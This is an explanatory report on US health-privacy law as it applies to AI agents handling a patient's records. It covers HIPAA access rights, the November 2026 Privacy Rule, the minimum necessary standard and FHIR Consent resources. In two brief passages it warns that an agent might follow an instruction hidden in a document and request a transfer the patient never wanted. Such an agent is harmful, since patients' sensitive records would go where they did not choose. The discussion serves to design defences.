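HIPAA generally leaves in place state laws that protect privacy more strictly, such as the Minnesota Health Records Act. Under that act, a provider needs a patient's signed and dated consent to release their records to someone else, unless another law specifically authorises the release or an exception applies, such as an emergency. Consent normally lasts a year unless it specifies another period, though a patient can give consent for paying claims that doesn't expire. If Ruth's hospital were in Minnesota, its agent would have to confirm that she had a current consent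 on file before sending anything to her insurer, even her HbA1c results.

Washington's My Health My Data Act largely exempts PHI but covers consumer companies such as the maker of Ruth's assistant. The company needs her consent to collect health data beyond what is necessary for the service she requested, and separate consent to share data beyond what that service requires. To sell the data, it needs a signed authorisation that expires after one year. Ruth requested a history for her specialist, and using her record to develop a different product would be hard to describe as part of that service.

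A national operator has to apply whichever rule governs each patient's record, and these rules change. HHS tightened the federal rule for reproductive health care in 2024, and a Texas judge struck down the change in June 2025. HHS did not appeal, according to The HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*. A program can track such differences only if someone records consent in a form that software can apply.

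### What each agent may see

For Ruth's two agents, federal law comes out as follows.

| Part of Ruth's record | Hospital's agent, filing the form | Ruth's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes diagnosis, prescriptions, visit notes | Yes, without consent, as far as the form needs them | Yes, at her request |
| Laboratory results | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, at her request |
| Psychotherapy notes | No, unless she signs an authorisation for this use | Only if she signs an authorisation and the hospital chooses to release them |
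| Addiction summary | Not without a Part 2 consent that covers payment, and the form does not need it | Generally yes, at her request |

The last cell needs a qualification. Part 2 does not prevent a patient from seeing her own records, but the assistant's copy goes to a company's server rather than directly to Ruth. A cautious hospital might ask her for written consent that names the company.

### Training a model on patients' records

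The definition of health care operations lists purposes rather than techniques, so whether it covers a hospital training a model on its charts depends on what the training is for. The definition includes quality assessment and improvement, but, in the text that Bricker Graydon reproduces, only if "generalizable knowledge is not the primary purpose" of any resulting studies. A hospital that tunes a model on its own charts to catch its own missed follow-up appointments has a good argument that this is operations, and a contractor may do the work for it. A vendor that uses the same charts to improve a product for every customer is mainly serving itself, so it would normally need signed authorisations, or approval under the research rules, where a review board can waive the signature. If the vendor pays for the charts, the hospital may also be selling PHI.

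Most developers would rather use de-identified data, which HIPAA does not protect. A hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, including every date about the patient more precise than a year, provided it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. A contractor may de-identify the hospital's records for its own use only if its agreement with the hospital allows this. Free text is harder to de-identify, because a note may identify a patient through an unusual combination of job, town and illness without naming them.

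*Dinerstein v. Google* concerned several years of patient records that the University of Chicago's medical center gave Google to develop software that predicts medical events. The center had removed names but left in treatment dates and free-text notes, so the records did not meet the 18-identifier test. The university received a licence to use the resulting models, which Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, argued was payment for PHI. A federal district court dismissed his lawsuit in 2020. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in 2023 because he had not shown a concrete injury, since Google had promised not to identify patients and he did not allege that it had tried. The appeals court therefore did not decide whether the exchange was a sale that needed his signed authorisation.

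## The patient's right of access and agents that patients choose

Ruth's assistant gets her records on a different legal basis from the hospital's agent. HIPAA allows the hospital to use her chart for payment, but it requires the hospital to give Ruth a copy when she asks, including through an app if she requests it. The hospital must comply even if it thinks the app's maker is careless. Once the copy reaches a company that HIPAA doesn't cover, other, mostly weaker laws protect it.

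### What the hospital must hand over

Section 164.524 of the Privacy Rule gives a patient the right to inspect and copy the PHI in her "designated record set". This set consists of a provider's medical and billing records, a health plan's enrolment and claims records, and any other records either uses to make decisions about patients. The right lasts as long as the hospital keeps the records, and it covers documents from elsewhere, such as the summary from Ruth's addiction clinic. A patient doesn't have to give a reason for her request.

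The hospital can refuse Ruth access on only a few grounds. The right does not cover psychotherapy notes or information that the hospital compiled for a lawsuit, and special rules apply to prisoners and to research still in progress. A licensed professional can also deny access that is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety, but not merely because a diagnosis might upset Ruth. If access is denied on safety grounds, she can ask for a second professional to review the decision.

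None of these grounds concerns the app. HHS said in 2019 guidance that a provider may not withhold records because it dislikes what an app might do with them, even if the app will share the data or store it unencrypted. The HIPAA Guide describes one exception, for a provider that can show the connection would endanger its own systems. HHS also said in the 2019 guidance that HIPAA does not make a hospital liable for what an app's maker does later if the patient chose the app and the maker does not work for the hospital.

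A signed authorisation is weaker than an access request because it only permits the hospital to send the records, and it must include details that an access request can omit. A company is therefore better off using access requests than authorisation forms when its patients could make them. Hospitals sometimes wrongly tell a patient to complete an authorisation form for her own records, which demands more of her than the right of access does.

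### Copies for other people: Ciox v. Azar

Patients also want to send records to other people, such as a lawyer. In 2009 Congress gave them the right to have a provider send electronic copies from their electronic health record to anyone they clearly name. In 2013 HHS extended this right to all records, including paper ones, and in 2016 it told providers to charge no more for such copies than patients pay for their own copies. A law firm could then get a client's file at the patient's price by having the client sign the request.

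Ciox Health, a company that answers records requests for hospitals, sued HHS. In *Ciox Health v. Azar* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, DC, held that HHS could not extend the right to have records sent to a third party beyond electronic copies from an electronic health record, and that it had imposed the fee limit without the public comment process the law requires. A patient who wanted her paper file sent directly to her lawyer would again need to sign an authorisation, and the provider could charge more for the copy.

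After the ruling, Ruth's rights when she uses an app depend on whether the app's maker is "another person". If so, she has only the narrower right and may have to pay. If the app is just a way for her to get her own copy, she has the full right at the patient's price.

### The rule of November 2026

The new Privacy Rule follows the second view. According to Health Data Management, a person's own access right now includes receiving electronic information through a personal health app, if the organisation can produce it in that form and format. Kristen Valdes, who runs the health-data company b.well, called this a "first party request". So Ruth's assistant can receive electronic records from anywhere in her designated record set, whereas her lawyer can demand only those in an electronic health record.

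HHS proposed the changes in January 2021 and published the final rule on 19 November 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848). GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a 3 December report from Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 19 January 2027. Organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply, according to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter. Until then they can keep to the old deadline, which JD Supra gives as 30 days plus one 30-day extension.

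| Subject | Before | Under the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to answer an access request | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | As soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days, plus one extension of up to 30 |
| Fees for electronic access | HHS guidance allowed an optional flat fee of up to $6.50 for an electronic copy | No fee through a portal, a personal health application or a certified interface |
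| Personal health applications | HHS guidance only | A defined term, and part of the patient's own right of access |
| Identity checks | A general duty to verify who is asking | The same duty, with a bar on unreasonable measures |
| Notice of privacy practices | Providers had to try to get a signed acknowledgement | No acknowledgement needed, though patients still get the notice |
| Social services and community groups | Often unclear whether a provider could share records | Sharing allowed without a signed authorisation, to coordinate one person's care |

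The 15-day limit applies whether the records are electronic, on paper or in an offsite archive. An organisation that needs the extension must write to the patient within those 15 days, explain the delay and say when it will finish. With the extension, the longest lawful wait falls from 60 days to 45. A shorter deadline in state law still applies. HIPAA Path's *HIPAA 15-Day Access Rule*, an article from a compliance directory, adds that the deadline doesn't pause while the organisation asks the patient to clarify her request, and that an organisation can't require patients to make requests through its portal.

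HHS dropped several of its 2021 proposals. The final rule does not require providers to put urgent requests first, forward a request to another provider, accept spoken instructions to send records to a third party, or limit what they charge third parties for copies. HHS had also proposed limiting extensions to 15 days, which would have cut the longest wait to 30 days.

HHS expects the rule to save about $798 million a year, and HIPAA Path attributes those savings to the end of the acknowledgement form. Gayed reports that the fee changes shift only about $1.47 million a year from organisations to patients. That small figure suggests that few patients were paying for electronic copies, so the shorter deadline and the explicit right to use an app probably matter more to Ruth than the free transfer.

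The social services provision will affect the hospital's agents more than Ruth's. If Ruth missed appointments because she was losing her flat, a hospital agent coordinating her care could send relevant details to a housing charity without her signature. Many such charities are outside HIPAA. Details sent to one of them would lose HIPAA's protection, as the assistant's copy does, and Ruth would not have chosen the recipient.

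### Does the definition fit an assistant that acts?

The definition of a personal health application is mostly about whom the software serves. Pennic gives as examples the tools in Medicare's app library and apps that retrieve a patient's records through TEFCA, the federally backed agreement between record networks. Pennic's account of the definition doesn't limit what else the app may do. An assistant that reads Ruth's chart, writes her history and then books an appointment should qualify if it does all this for her.

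The right of access is narrower than the definition, because it entitles Ruth only to inspect her records and get a copy. If the assistant finds that the chart lists a penicillin allergy she doesn't have, it has no right to correct the entry. Ruth can ask for a correction under a separate section of the Privacy Rule, and the assistant can draft the request, but the hospital decides whether to accept it. The right of access doesn't cover booking a visit or messaging a doctor either. A hospital could switch off all of these functions for outside software and still comply with the right of access.

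An assistant that serves its maker as well as its user is a harder case. The definition of a personal health application that HHS proposed in 2021 required that the information be controlled by the individual or managed primarily for her, and not primarily for another party "such as the application developer". If the final definition works the same way, a hospital might argue that an assistant doesn't qualify if its maker trains models on users' charts or sells advertising based on them. Accepting that argument would again let hospitals refuse access because they distrust an app. It seems better to ask who directs the app's use and leave the maker's conduct to consumer law. Even if the hospital won the argument, Ruth could still have it send an electronic copy of her electronic health record to the company as a third party, perhaps for a fee.

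An assistant that Ruth's insurer offers in its own app doesn't meet the definition, because a covered entity manages it. This protects her better in one respect, since whatever the insurer receives stays PHI. But the insurer decides which care to pay for, and she may not want it to read her addiction summary.

### How consumer assistants connect to records

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for health questions. At launch, US users could connect their medical records through b.well, the company Valdes runs, and add data from services such as Apple Health. Later that month, Anthropic let US subscribers to its individual Pro and Max plans connect their records to Claude through the startup HealthEx. Both companies promised not to train their models on this health data. Both sell separate versions to hospitals under a business associate agreement.

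This kind of intermediary saves the AI company from building a connection to every hospital. It can find records in two ways. The simpler way is for Ruth to pick her hospital from a list, sign in on its login page and approve an access grant, as in the worked example. She has to repeat this for every provider. Valdes told a conference panel that she had dealt with more than 40 portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease and sees specialists in several states, and that many of the portals ran the same software. The other way is a network search, in which Ruth proves her identity once and the intermediary asks many organisations whether they hold records about her.

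Either way, the assistant may receive less than Ruth's full record. Certified record systems must offer a standard interface for a core set of data, such as diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and many notes. This set often leaves out old scanned letters, X-ray images and billing files. Ruth can demand these too, but they may take the full 15 days and arrive as PDFs. If the assistant writes her history on the first evening, it will have only the core set, and unless it tells her so, she and the specialist may think the history is complete. Valdes blamed this kind of gap for an incident in her daughter's care, in which one system had not shared a warning against a treatment. She gave no clinical details that would let anyone check the cause, and she has a commercial interest in easier connections.

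The intermediary is another company that holds the data. Ruth's laboratory results could pass from the hospital to the intermediary, then to the assistant's maker and its cloud host. HIPAA prescribes the agreements that hospitals must sign with their contractors, but these companies write their own terms, which Ruth has probably not read.

### Proving that the patient is asking

A hospital must verify the identity of anyone who requests protected health information (PHI) if it doesn't already know who they are. For a portal login, it relies on the checks it made when the patient registered. After that, the password shows only that someone controls the account, so a relative who knows the password can log in too.

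A network search needs stronger proof of identity, because the person asking may be unknown to every hospital in the network. In the usual method, called identity proofing, Ruth photographs her driving licence or passport, a specialist company checks that the document is genuine, and software compares its photograph with a live picture of her face. This roughly matches the second of three assurance levels set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, which is the level TEFCA requires for patients who request their own records.

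Identity proofing establishes only who is asking. HIPAA Path reports that CHIME (an association of hospital technology executives) and a coalition of healthcare organisations warned HHS that it is separate from patient matching, which picks out the right record, and from confirming that the patient authorised this particular recipient. Suppose another Ruth Keller was born on the same day as our Ruth and lives in the same city. Our Ruth could pass the face check and still receive the other woman's chart, or a mixture of both. A person reading the records might notice an unfamiliar operation, but an assistant that merges everything into one fluent page could hide the error.

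Published accounts differ on how far the new rule limits identity checks. Gayed reports that it prohibits measures that impede access when a less burdensome measure is practicable. HIPAA Path reports that organisations keep their discretion and need not always choose the least burdensome method. Both can be right if the rule forbids only checks that impede access. On either account, a hospital that demands a notarised form or an in-person visit is likely to break the rule.

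It is less clear whether the hospital may contact Ruth to confirm that she wants a particular app to receive her records. The rule lets the hospital contact a patient when it doubts the authority of someone she has named to receive records, but it does not specifically confirm the same for apps. The check is useful with agents because an agent might misread an instruction, or follow one hidden in a document, and request a transfer Ruth never wanted. A text message that she can answer in seconds hardly seems an unreasonable barrier, at least if the hospital sends one for every app and not only for those it dislikes.

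### What protects the copy afterwards

The assistant's maker has no HIPAA duties for Ruth's copy of her records, so her protection depends first on what the company promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce those promises because the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. If the company promises not to train on her records and then does, the FTC can sue. Without that promise, the FTC would have to show that the training was unfair, which is harder. The company can also change its terms, but the FTC has long held that applying a major change to data a company already has, without the user's agreement, may break the law.

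The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers electronic health records that a company manages for an individual and that can draw on several sources. Ruth's assistant fits that description, so its maker must tell her and the FTC about a breach. Under the 2024 version of the rule, a breach includes the company's own disclosure of her data without her authorisation.

The FTC first enforced the rule against GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts and online medical visits. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had promised never to share users' health information with advertisers, then sent details of their medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and others, and should have reported this sharing as a breach. In February 2023 a federal court approved a settlement under which GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising.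 GoodRx admitted no wrongdoing, and because the case settled, the court did not rule on the FTC's broad reading of "breach". The FTC wrote that reading into the rule in 2024.

More recently the FTC withdrew a 2021 policy statement on breaches by health apps, but the 2024 rule still stands. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives as one reason for the withdrawal that the rule had superseded the statement. It also cites a case that the FTC and several states brought in July 2026 against Hims & Hers, a telehealth company, over its privacy practices.

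The breach rule leaves a large gap, because it does not limit what the company may do with Ruth's permission. If she agreed to "share data with partners to improve your experience", the dispute will be over whether that counts as authorisation. Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further by imposing the consent requirements described earlier. It also lets consumers sue, and gives them a right to have their health data deleted, both by the company that collected it and by companies that received it from that company. If Ruth lived in Washington, she could make the assistant's maker erase her addiction history, but she couldn't make the hospital do so, because HIPAA contains no right to deletion. In most states she would depend on a general privacy law, if there is one, and on the company's terms. The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, a bill in Congress, would put federal privacy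 duties on companies like this one.

One federal protection still applies to the addiction summary. 42 CFR Part 2 restricts the use of such records to bring criminal charges against a patient, and that restriction also covers information she obtained through her own access. The rule does not stop the company from using the summary to choose which advertisements she sees.

### Patient choice and lost protection

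Supporters of open access point out that the record is about Ruth and that she bears the consequences if a doctor misses something in it. If a hospital is allowed to block an app "for her protection", it could also block a competitor's app, and patients can't easily tell which motive it has. Hughes reported that Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS Office for Civil Rights, is "convinced" that the new rule will improve data sharing and care coordination. Lisa Bari of Innovaccer, who spoke on the same panel as Valdes, argued that patients and clinicians are trying to "retrofit a system that was built for billing", and that different tools should be able to work from one shared record.

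A more practical argument for allowing the connection is that some patients share their records with chatbots anyway, as the KFF survey found. A patient who can't connect her chart can photograph it. The company then gets much of the same sensitive information, but the record has more gaps and she has no access grant to withdraw. Blocking the connection would give the chatbot a less accurate history without keeping much of it private.

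Critics can answer that ease matters. A few photographs of test results contain much less than nine years of notes, and most people would never copy out the whole chart by hand. Patients may also think that HIPAA still protects their data after it is transferred. Jennifer Oliva, writing on Techdirt in September 2026, described the law as "narrower than its reputation suggests". A patient who approves a transfer on that mistaken belief makes a poorly informed choice. She also can't fully undo it, because disconnecting the assistant stops future transfers but the company may still have the old copy and whatever its software inferred from it. Her chart may also describe the illnesses of relatives who haven't agreed to the transfer.

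Oliva's article also weakens the critics' case a little. She points out that organisations can share, sell or give the government even the records HIPAA covers, in ways that may surprise patients. Ruth still gives up real protection when she connects her assistant, but less than she might think.

On balance, it is better to regulate the company that receives the copy than to let the hospital decide which companies may have it. The hospital knows little about an app's internal practices and has its own interests. It can still tell Ruth, on the page where she approves the transfer, that the company's terms, not HIPAA, will protect the copy. That warning won't help much if she can only approve the release of her whole record. Ruth would be safer if she asked for less, but she is using the assistant partly because she doesn't know which parts of her record the specialist will need.

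## The minimum necessary standard

Ruth can ask for her whole record without giving a reason. The hospital's agent has less freedom, even if its access grant covers the whole chart, because HIPAA's minimum necessary standard limits most uses of PHI to what the purpose requires. The standard is HIPAA's main limit on how much an agent may read. HHS wrote it for organisations that decide in advance which employees need which records, so it is poorly suited to an agent that chooses its own queries.

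### What the rule requires

Section 164.502(b) of the Privacy Rule requires a covered entity to make "reasonable efforts" to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for its purpose when it uses PHI, discloses it, or requests it from another covered entity or a business associate. Business associates have the same duty, so a vendor that runs a hospital's AI agent can itself violate the rule.

Section 164.514(d) sets out the procedures:

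- For uses inside the organisation, the hospital must identify which members of its workforce need PHI, which categories of PHI they need, and on what conditions. It must then make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly.
- For routine disclosures, such as a common insurance form, it may write a standard protocol that limits what it sends.
- For any other disclosure, it must have criteria for limiting the information and review each request individually against them.

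Similar rules apply when the hospital requests records from others. The hospital may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified the whole record as reasonably necessary. This justification can be set out in a general policy rather than written for each patient.

An AI agent isn't a member of the workforce, so the procedure for internal uses doesn't mention it. If the hospital runs the agent itself, it is sensible to give the agent no more access than the employee whose work it does. If a vendor runs it, the hospital discloses PHI to the vendor each time the agent fetches a record. A hospital that files hundreds of glucose-monitor forms a year can write a protocol listing the records the agent may fetch for those forms.

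Being unable to predict which records the next form will require is a weak reason to give the agent the whole chart. The regulation requires individual review when a disclosure is too unusual for a protocol. The hospital could have an employee approve the list of records for each unfamiliar form, though this would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

### When the limit does not apply

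Section 164.502(b)(2) exempts six kinds of activity:

- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and requests by a provider for treatment;
- uses or disclosures made to the patient;
- uses or disclosures under a signed authorisation;
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement;
- uses or disclosures that another law requires;
- uses or disclosures needed to comply with HIPAA's own rules, which include the required fields in standard electronic transactions.

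The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests but not internal uses, so a hospital must still decide which of its own staff can open which charts. The hospital can give treating doctors broad access, because a doctor often can't tell in advance which part of a patient's history will matter. If Ruth's new specialist asks the hospital for her chart, the exception applies and the hospital doesn't have to limit what it sends.

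The minimum necessary standard doesn't apply to disclosures made under a signed authorisation, but the authorisation itself limits what can be disclosed. If Ruth authorises the release of her glucose readings, the hospital can't add her visit notes.

The last exception matters for prior authorisation, because HIPAA has a standard electronic transaction for those requests. The hospital can complete the required fields without asking whether the insurer needs each one. Optional fields and attached notes are still subject to the minimum necessary standard.

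### Care coordination and the November 2026 rule

In 2021 HHS proposed another exception, which would have lifted the limit when a provider or health plan coordinated care or managed a case for an individual patient (California Hospital Association, *Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2021). At present, if a care manager at Ruth's insurer asks the hospital for records to help her control her diabetes, the hospital generally has to limit what it sends. A doctor asking for the same records to treat her faces no such limit, and under the proposal the care manager wouldn't have either.

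In July 2026, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, still listed the exception only as something the final rule might contain. The rule HHS published in November has a related provision. Gayed identifies section 164.506(c)(6) as the source of the new permission to share PHI with social services and community groups.

That provision determines who may receive the information, but not how much. It is uncertain whether HHS also adopted the exception, so an operator should assume that the limit applies unless it finds the exception in the final text of section 164.502(b)(2). Even the version proposed in 2021 covered only providers and health plans, so a hospital agent writing to a housing charity about Ruth's missed appointments would still have had to leave out whatever the charity didn't need. That version also wouldn't have covered the glucose-monitor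 form, which is payment work.

### Does reading the whole chart break the rule?

Privacy advocates worry that AI systems encourage organisations to collect more than they need. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group with no connection to the record vendor Epic, made this point in comments to HHS. EPIC (2026) wrote that generative AI has given companies "a nearly infinite appetite for more data". This is a claim about companies in general, and it doesn't show that any particular hospital has broken the law. A more precise argument about Ruth's form has four premises:

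1. When the agent reads an item in Ruth's chart, the hospital uses or discloses that item.
2. No exception covers filing this form.
3. The form needs only a few of the items in the chart.
4. With reasonable efforts, the hospital could have kept the agent to those items.

If all four are true, an agent that reads the whole chart puts the hospital in breach of the minimum necessary standard, even if the finished form contains only necessary information.

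**Is reading by software a "use"?** HIPAA's definition of "use" includes the "examination, or analysis" of information within the organisation that holds it, and it doesn't require a human reader. A hospital could object that it would be absurd if every search broke the minimum necessary standard, since ordinary software has always processed records nobody needed. For example, a database may scan thousands of results to find two, and a nightly backup copies every chart.

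But a database search passes on only the two results it finds. Everything an agent fetches goes into the language model's input, where it can influence the form, and some of it may stay in a log or in the agent's memory. That looks much more like examination. The objection fails in Ruth's case anyway, because an outside vendor runs the agent. The hospital has disclosed her chart once the vendor receives it, even if the model uses little of the text.

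The treatment exception doesn't cover the form, although the hospital might call the whole task treatment because the monitor is for Ruth's care. HIPAA classes preauthorisation as payment, and neither the insurer nor the vendor is a provider treating Ruth.

The minimum necessary standard doesn't apply if the new specialist's agent requests Ruth's chart in order to treat her, because requests for treatment are exempt. Disclosures to Ruth's own assistant are also exempt, as disclosures to the patient. If a hospital agent summarises her chart for her doctor before a visit, the standard applies because the use is internal, but the doctor's need for a full history is a good justification for reading widely.

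The minimum necessary standard is harder to apply when one agent does both clinical and billing work. The agent might read the whole chart on Monday to brief the doctor, then use its memory of the chart on Tuesday to complete the insurance form. The payment work on Tuesday is a new use with its own limit, but the agent requests nothing from the FHIR server that day, so the problem wouldn't appear in the server logs. The operator would have to keep the agent's memory from clinical work separate from the memory available for billing.

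The hospital is responsible for deciding what the form needs, but it can often rely on the insurer's request. Section 164.514(d) lets a covered entity treat another covered entity's request as the minimum necessary if that is reasonable in the circumstances. The hospital can therefore treat the four items in the insurer's policy as the minimum. If the insurer's own agent asked for "all available records", it would be hard to call reliance on that request reasonable, because the insurer's published policy requires much less. The insurer would probably be breaking the rule too, because its requests are subject to the same limit.

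The hospital and the vendor remain legally responsible for what the agent reads, even when it picks its own queries. To defend a query, they would need to show that they had set sensible limits for the agent and checked whether it followed them. Showing that the agent judged the query useful is not enough.

The agent's defenders are right that nobody can always tell whether a document is needed before opening it. A clerk looking for evidence of low blood sugar might open three letters and find it in the third. The duty is to make reasonable efforts, so opening the first two was not a violation if they were sensible places to look. An agent should get the same allowance. But this justifies searching likely places, not fetching nine years of records when the insurer's list names four items that the server can find by code.

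Clearly, the hospital could reasonably have done better with coded data such as laboratory results, because FHIR already supports narrow requests. Free text is harder, since a single clinic letter may mix relevant evidence with unrelated and sensitive facts. Access grants can't always be limited to the necessary data either. The hospital can still put a small conventional program between the agent and the server to let only approved queries through.

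So the argument works for Ruth's form. It would be weaker if an insurer wanted evidence scattered through years of clinic letters, because the third and fourth premises would be in doubt.

### How much three designs would expose

Suppose Ruth's chart contains 1,800 FHIR resources, excluding the psychologist's separate notes and the administrative details that identify her and her insurance. The insurer's policy requires four of those resources, or one in 450. These numbers are invented.

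The hospital could let its agent retrieve them in three ways. It could load the whole chart into the model. It could fetch every resource of the three types that contain the evidence, namely diagnoses, prescriptions and observations. Or it could ask for particular codes and dates, as in this request for Ruth's two latest HbA1c results:

`GET /Observation?patient=patient123&code=4548-4&_sort=-date&_count=2`

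| Kind of resource | Needed | Read: whole chart | Read: three types | Read: coded queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnoses | 1 | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Prescriptions | 1 | 96 | 96 | 3 |
| Laboratory results and other observations | 2 | 1,240 | 1,240 | 2 |
| Notes, letters and other documents | 0 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit entries | 0 | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 7 |
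| Read but not needed | – | 1,796 | 1,346 | 3 |

The form needs only one diabetes-related diagnosis and one current insulin prescription, but Ruth has two such diagnoses and three such prescriptions, so the coded queries return three extra items.

Filtering by type keeps out the addiction summary because it is a document, but the agent still reads three quarters of the chart. The patient's prescriptions and diagnoses could reveal the addiction.

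All three designs can produce the same four-item form. A privacy officer who checks only what reaches the insurer would therefore see no difference, although the whole-chart design sends the vendor 1,796 resources it doesn't need. If the hospital files forms for 1,000 patients with similar charts, the vendor receives about 1.8 million unneeded resources under that design and about 3,000 with coded queries. A security failure at the vendor could then expose far more under the whole-chart design, particularly if the vendor keeps what the agent reads.

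The coded queries don't fully solve the problem if the agent can still reach everything else. The rule on internal uses limits access, so it isn't enough for an agent authorised to read the whole chart to request only a little most of the time. The agent might behave differently when a query returns nothing or a document contains a misleading instruction. Using a program to block unapproved queries is safer than telling the agent to be careful.

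Suppose the insurer also wants proof that Ruth has been taught to use the monitor, and the only proof is in her visit notes. The hospital could let the agent open the three notes from her diabetes clinic in the past six months. The agent would then read ten resources in all, still a tiny part of the chart. One of those notes might mention her addiction, and the hospital can't easily keep that from the agent unless a person or another program reads the notes first. The agent can at least copy only the sentence about training into the form, without attaching the notes.

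### When leaving data out does harm

The best reason for letting an agent read widely is that a narrow search can miss something important. HbA1c can be misleading in a patient with anaemia or a recent blood transfusion, and an agent that fetches only two HbA1c results would find neither. It might also miss a hospital stay for dangerously low blood sugar, which could strengthen Ruth's case for the monitor. If the insurer refuses the request because the form is incomplete, she has to wait longer for a device she needs.

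Missing information can do more harm in treatment. A doctor who doesn't know that Ruth was once addicted to opioids might prescribe her an opioid painkiller after surgery. HIPAA already addresses this risk by exempting disclosures to a treating provider from the minimum necessary standard and letting a hospital justify broad access for its own doctors. Part 2 may still keep the addiction summary from a doctor if Ruth hasn't consented. The risk to patients is a strong argument against strictly limiting what clinical agents can access, but it doesn't apply to an agent that files payment forms.

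A staged search deals with most of the risk for those forms. The agent starts with the items on the insurer's list. If one is missing or contradictory, it requests a specific additional category of records, and the operator's software or an employee approves the request. A doctor can review the form and add the hospital stay if it would help. This is slower than loading the chart at the start, and it will sometimes miss evidence that a wider search would find. But the insurer can ask for more if it receives too little, while Ruth can't undo the disclosure of her addiction history.

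The hospital should test this. It could run narrow and broad searches on the same sample of old forms and compare how often each would have given insurers enough evidence. If the broad search did no better, it would no longer be justified. If it did much better for one kind of form, the hospital would have grounds to widen the protocol for that kind of form only.

### The bill on AI and minimum necessary

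HHS has said little about how the standard applies to software that chooses its own queries. In 2009 Congress told HHS to issue guidance within 18 months on what "minimum necessary" means. In 2013 HHS said it still intended to do so.

The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, S.3097, would require it to address AI directly. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced the bill on 4 November 2025. The committee approved it 22–0 on 30 July 2026, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026), shows that Cassidy reported the bill to the full Senate with an amendment on 4 August.

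The amendment strengthened the AI provision, which originally asked HHS only for non-binding guidance. Budhraja (2026), writing for the health-data company Sahha, quotes the reported text, which would require HHS to issue regulations within a year of enactment. They would cover how the minimum necessary standard applies to health information, including information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" an AI system. The Senate health (HELP) committee's section-by-section summary still refers to guidance, as the original bill did.

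The word "operate" matters most for agents because a hospital that never trains a model on Ruth's chart still operates one when its agent reads the chart to complete a form. The bill leaves the details to HHS, whose regulations could settle whether the limit applies to everything an agent can reach, to what it reads, or only to what it sends on, and how long an operator may keep the text. The one-year deadline looks optimistic, since the November 2026 rule took almost six years from proposal to publication.

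The bill would also extend protections similar to HIPAA's to certain health information held by companies outside HIPAA, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces the Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. Under the original text of the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, those protections include minimum necessary requirements for requesting, using and disclosing the information, and a right to have it deleted.

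Under the bill, the maker of Ruth's assistant would have a minimum necessary duty of its own, subject to any exceptions HHS allowed. HHS would probably need to exempt requests that a patient deliberately makes, or the company might have to refuse Ruth the full history she asked for. Even with that exception, the company might have to stop its advertising or product teams from browsing her chart.

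The bill isn't law. When the committee reported it in August, it still needed to pass the full Senate and the House. If it doesn't pass both before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

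## Recording consent so that software can apply it

Suppose Ruth is willing to let her hospital share her laboratory results but wants only her new specialist to receive her addiction history. She writes this on a form, which an employee scans into her chart. An agent that opened the scan could read her refusal, but the FHIR server would still release the addiction summary. To make software apply the refusal, the hospital has to record it as structured data, label the records it concerns, and run a program that checks each request against the refusal and the labels. HL7, the standards body that publishes FHIR, has a format for each of the first two steps. US rules require hospitals to use very little of this.

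### The Consent resource

FHIR stores a patient's choice in a resource called Consent, which HL7's *Resource Consent* defines as "a record of a healthcare consumer's choices" about who may do what with which data. These are the main fields in recent versions:

| Field | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| `subject` | The person whose records the consent covers |
| `grantor` | Whoever gives the permission, usually the patient or a representative |
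| `grantee` | Whoever has to comply with the consent and enforce its prohibitions |
| `manager` | Whoever looks after the consent during its life |
| `date` and `period` | When the grantor agreed, and when the consent applies |
| `decision` | The basic answer, either permit or deny |
| `provision` | An exception to that answer, which can specify a recipient, an action, a purpose, a kind of data, a label or its own dates |

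An exception can have exceptions of its own. HL7 describes the result as a hierarchy in which each level narrows the rule above it. Ruth's choice would look roughly like this, without the codes and identifiers that a real resource contains:

```
Consent
  subject:   Ruth Keller
  grantor:   Ruth Keller
  grantee:   Ruth's hospital
  date:      1 December 2026
  period:    1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027
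  decision:  permit
  provision (exception: deny)
    action:         disclose
    securityLabel:  substance use
    provision (exception: permit)
      actor:    the new specialist's clinic, as recipient
      purpose:  treatment
```

The hospital may generally share Ruth's records, but it may disclose anything labelled as substance use only to the specialist's clinic for treatment. The "permit" at the top means only that Ruth doesn't object. The minimum necessary standard still applies, and some uses still require a signed authorisation.

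In this example the grantee is the hospital, because it has to carry out Ruth's wishes. The recipient of the data, which is easy to confuse with the grantee, appears lower down as an `actor`. HL7 allows people, care teams and organisations as grantees, but not a Device, the resource type that FHIR uses for equipment and software. So a consent can name an AI agent as a recipient but can't make it responsible for compliance. That fits HIPAA, which also places duties on persons.

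### From a signature to a rule

Ruth can agree orally, on paper or electronically. If she signs, the signature goes in a separate resource called Provenance, which records where another item came from. The hospital could also attach the scanned form to a Consent resource and leave the provisions empty. The resource would be valid, but software couldn't apply it.

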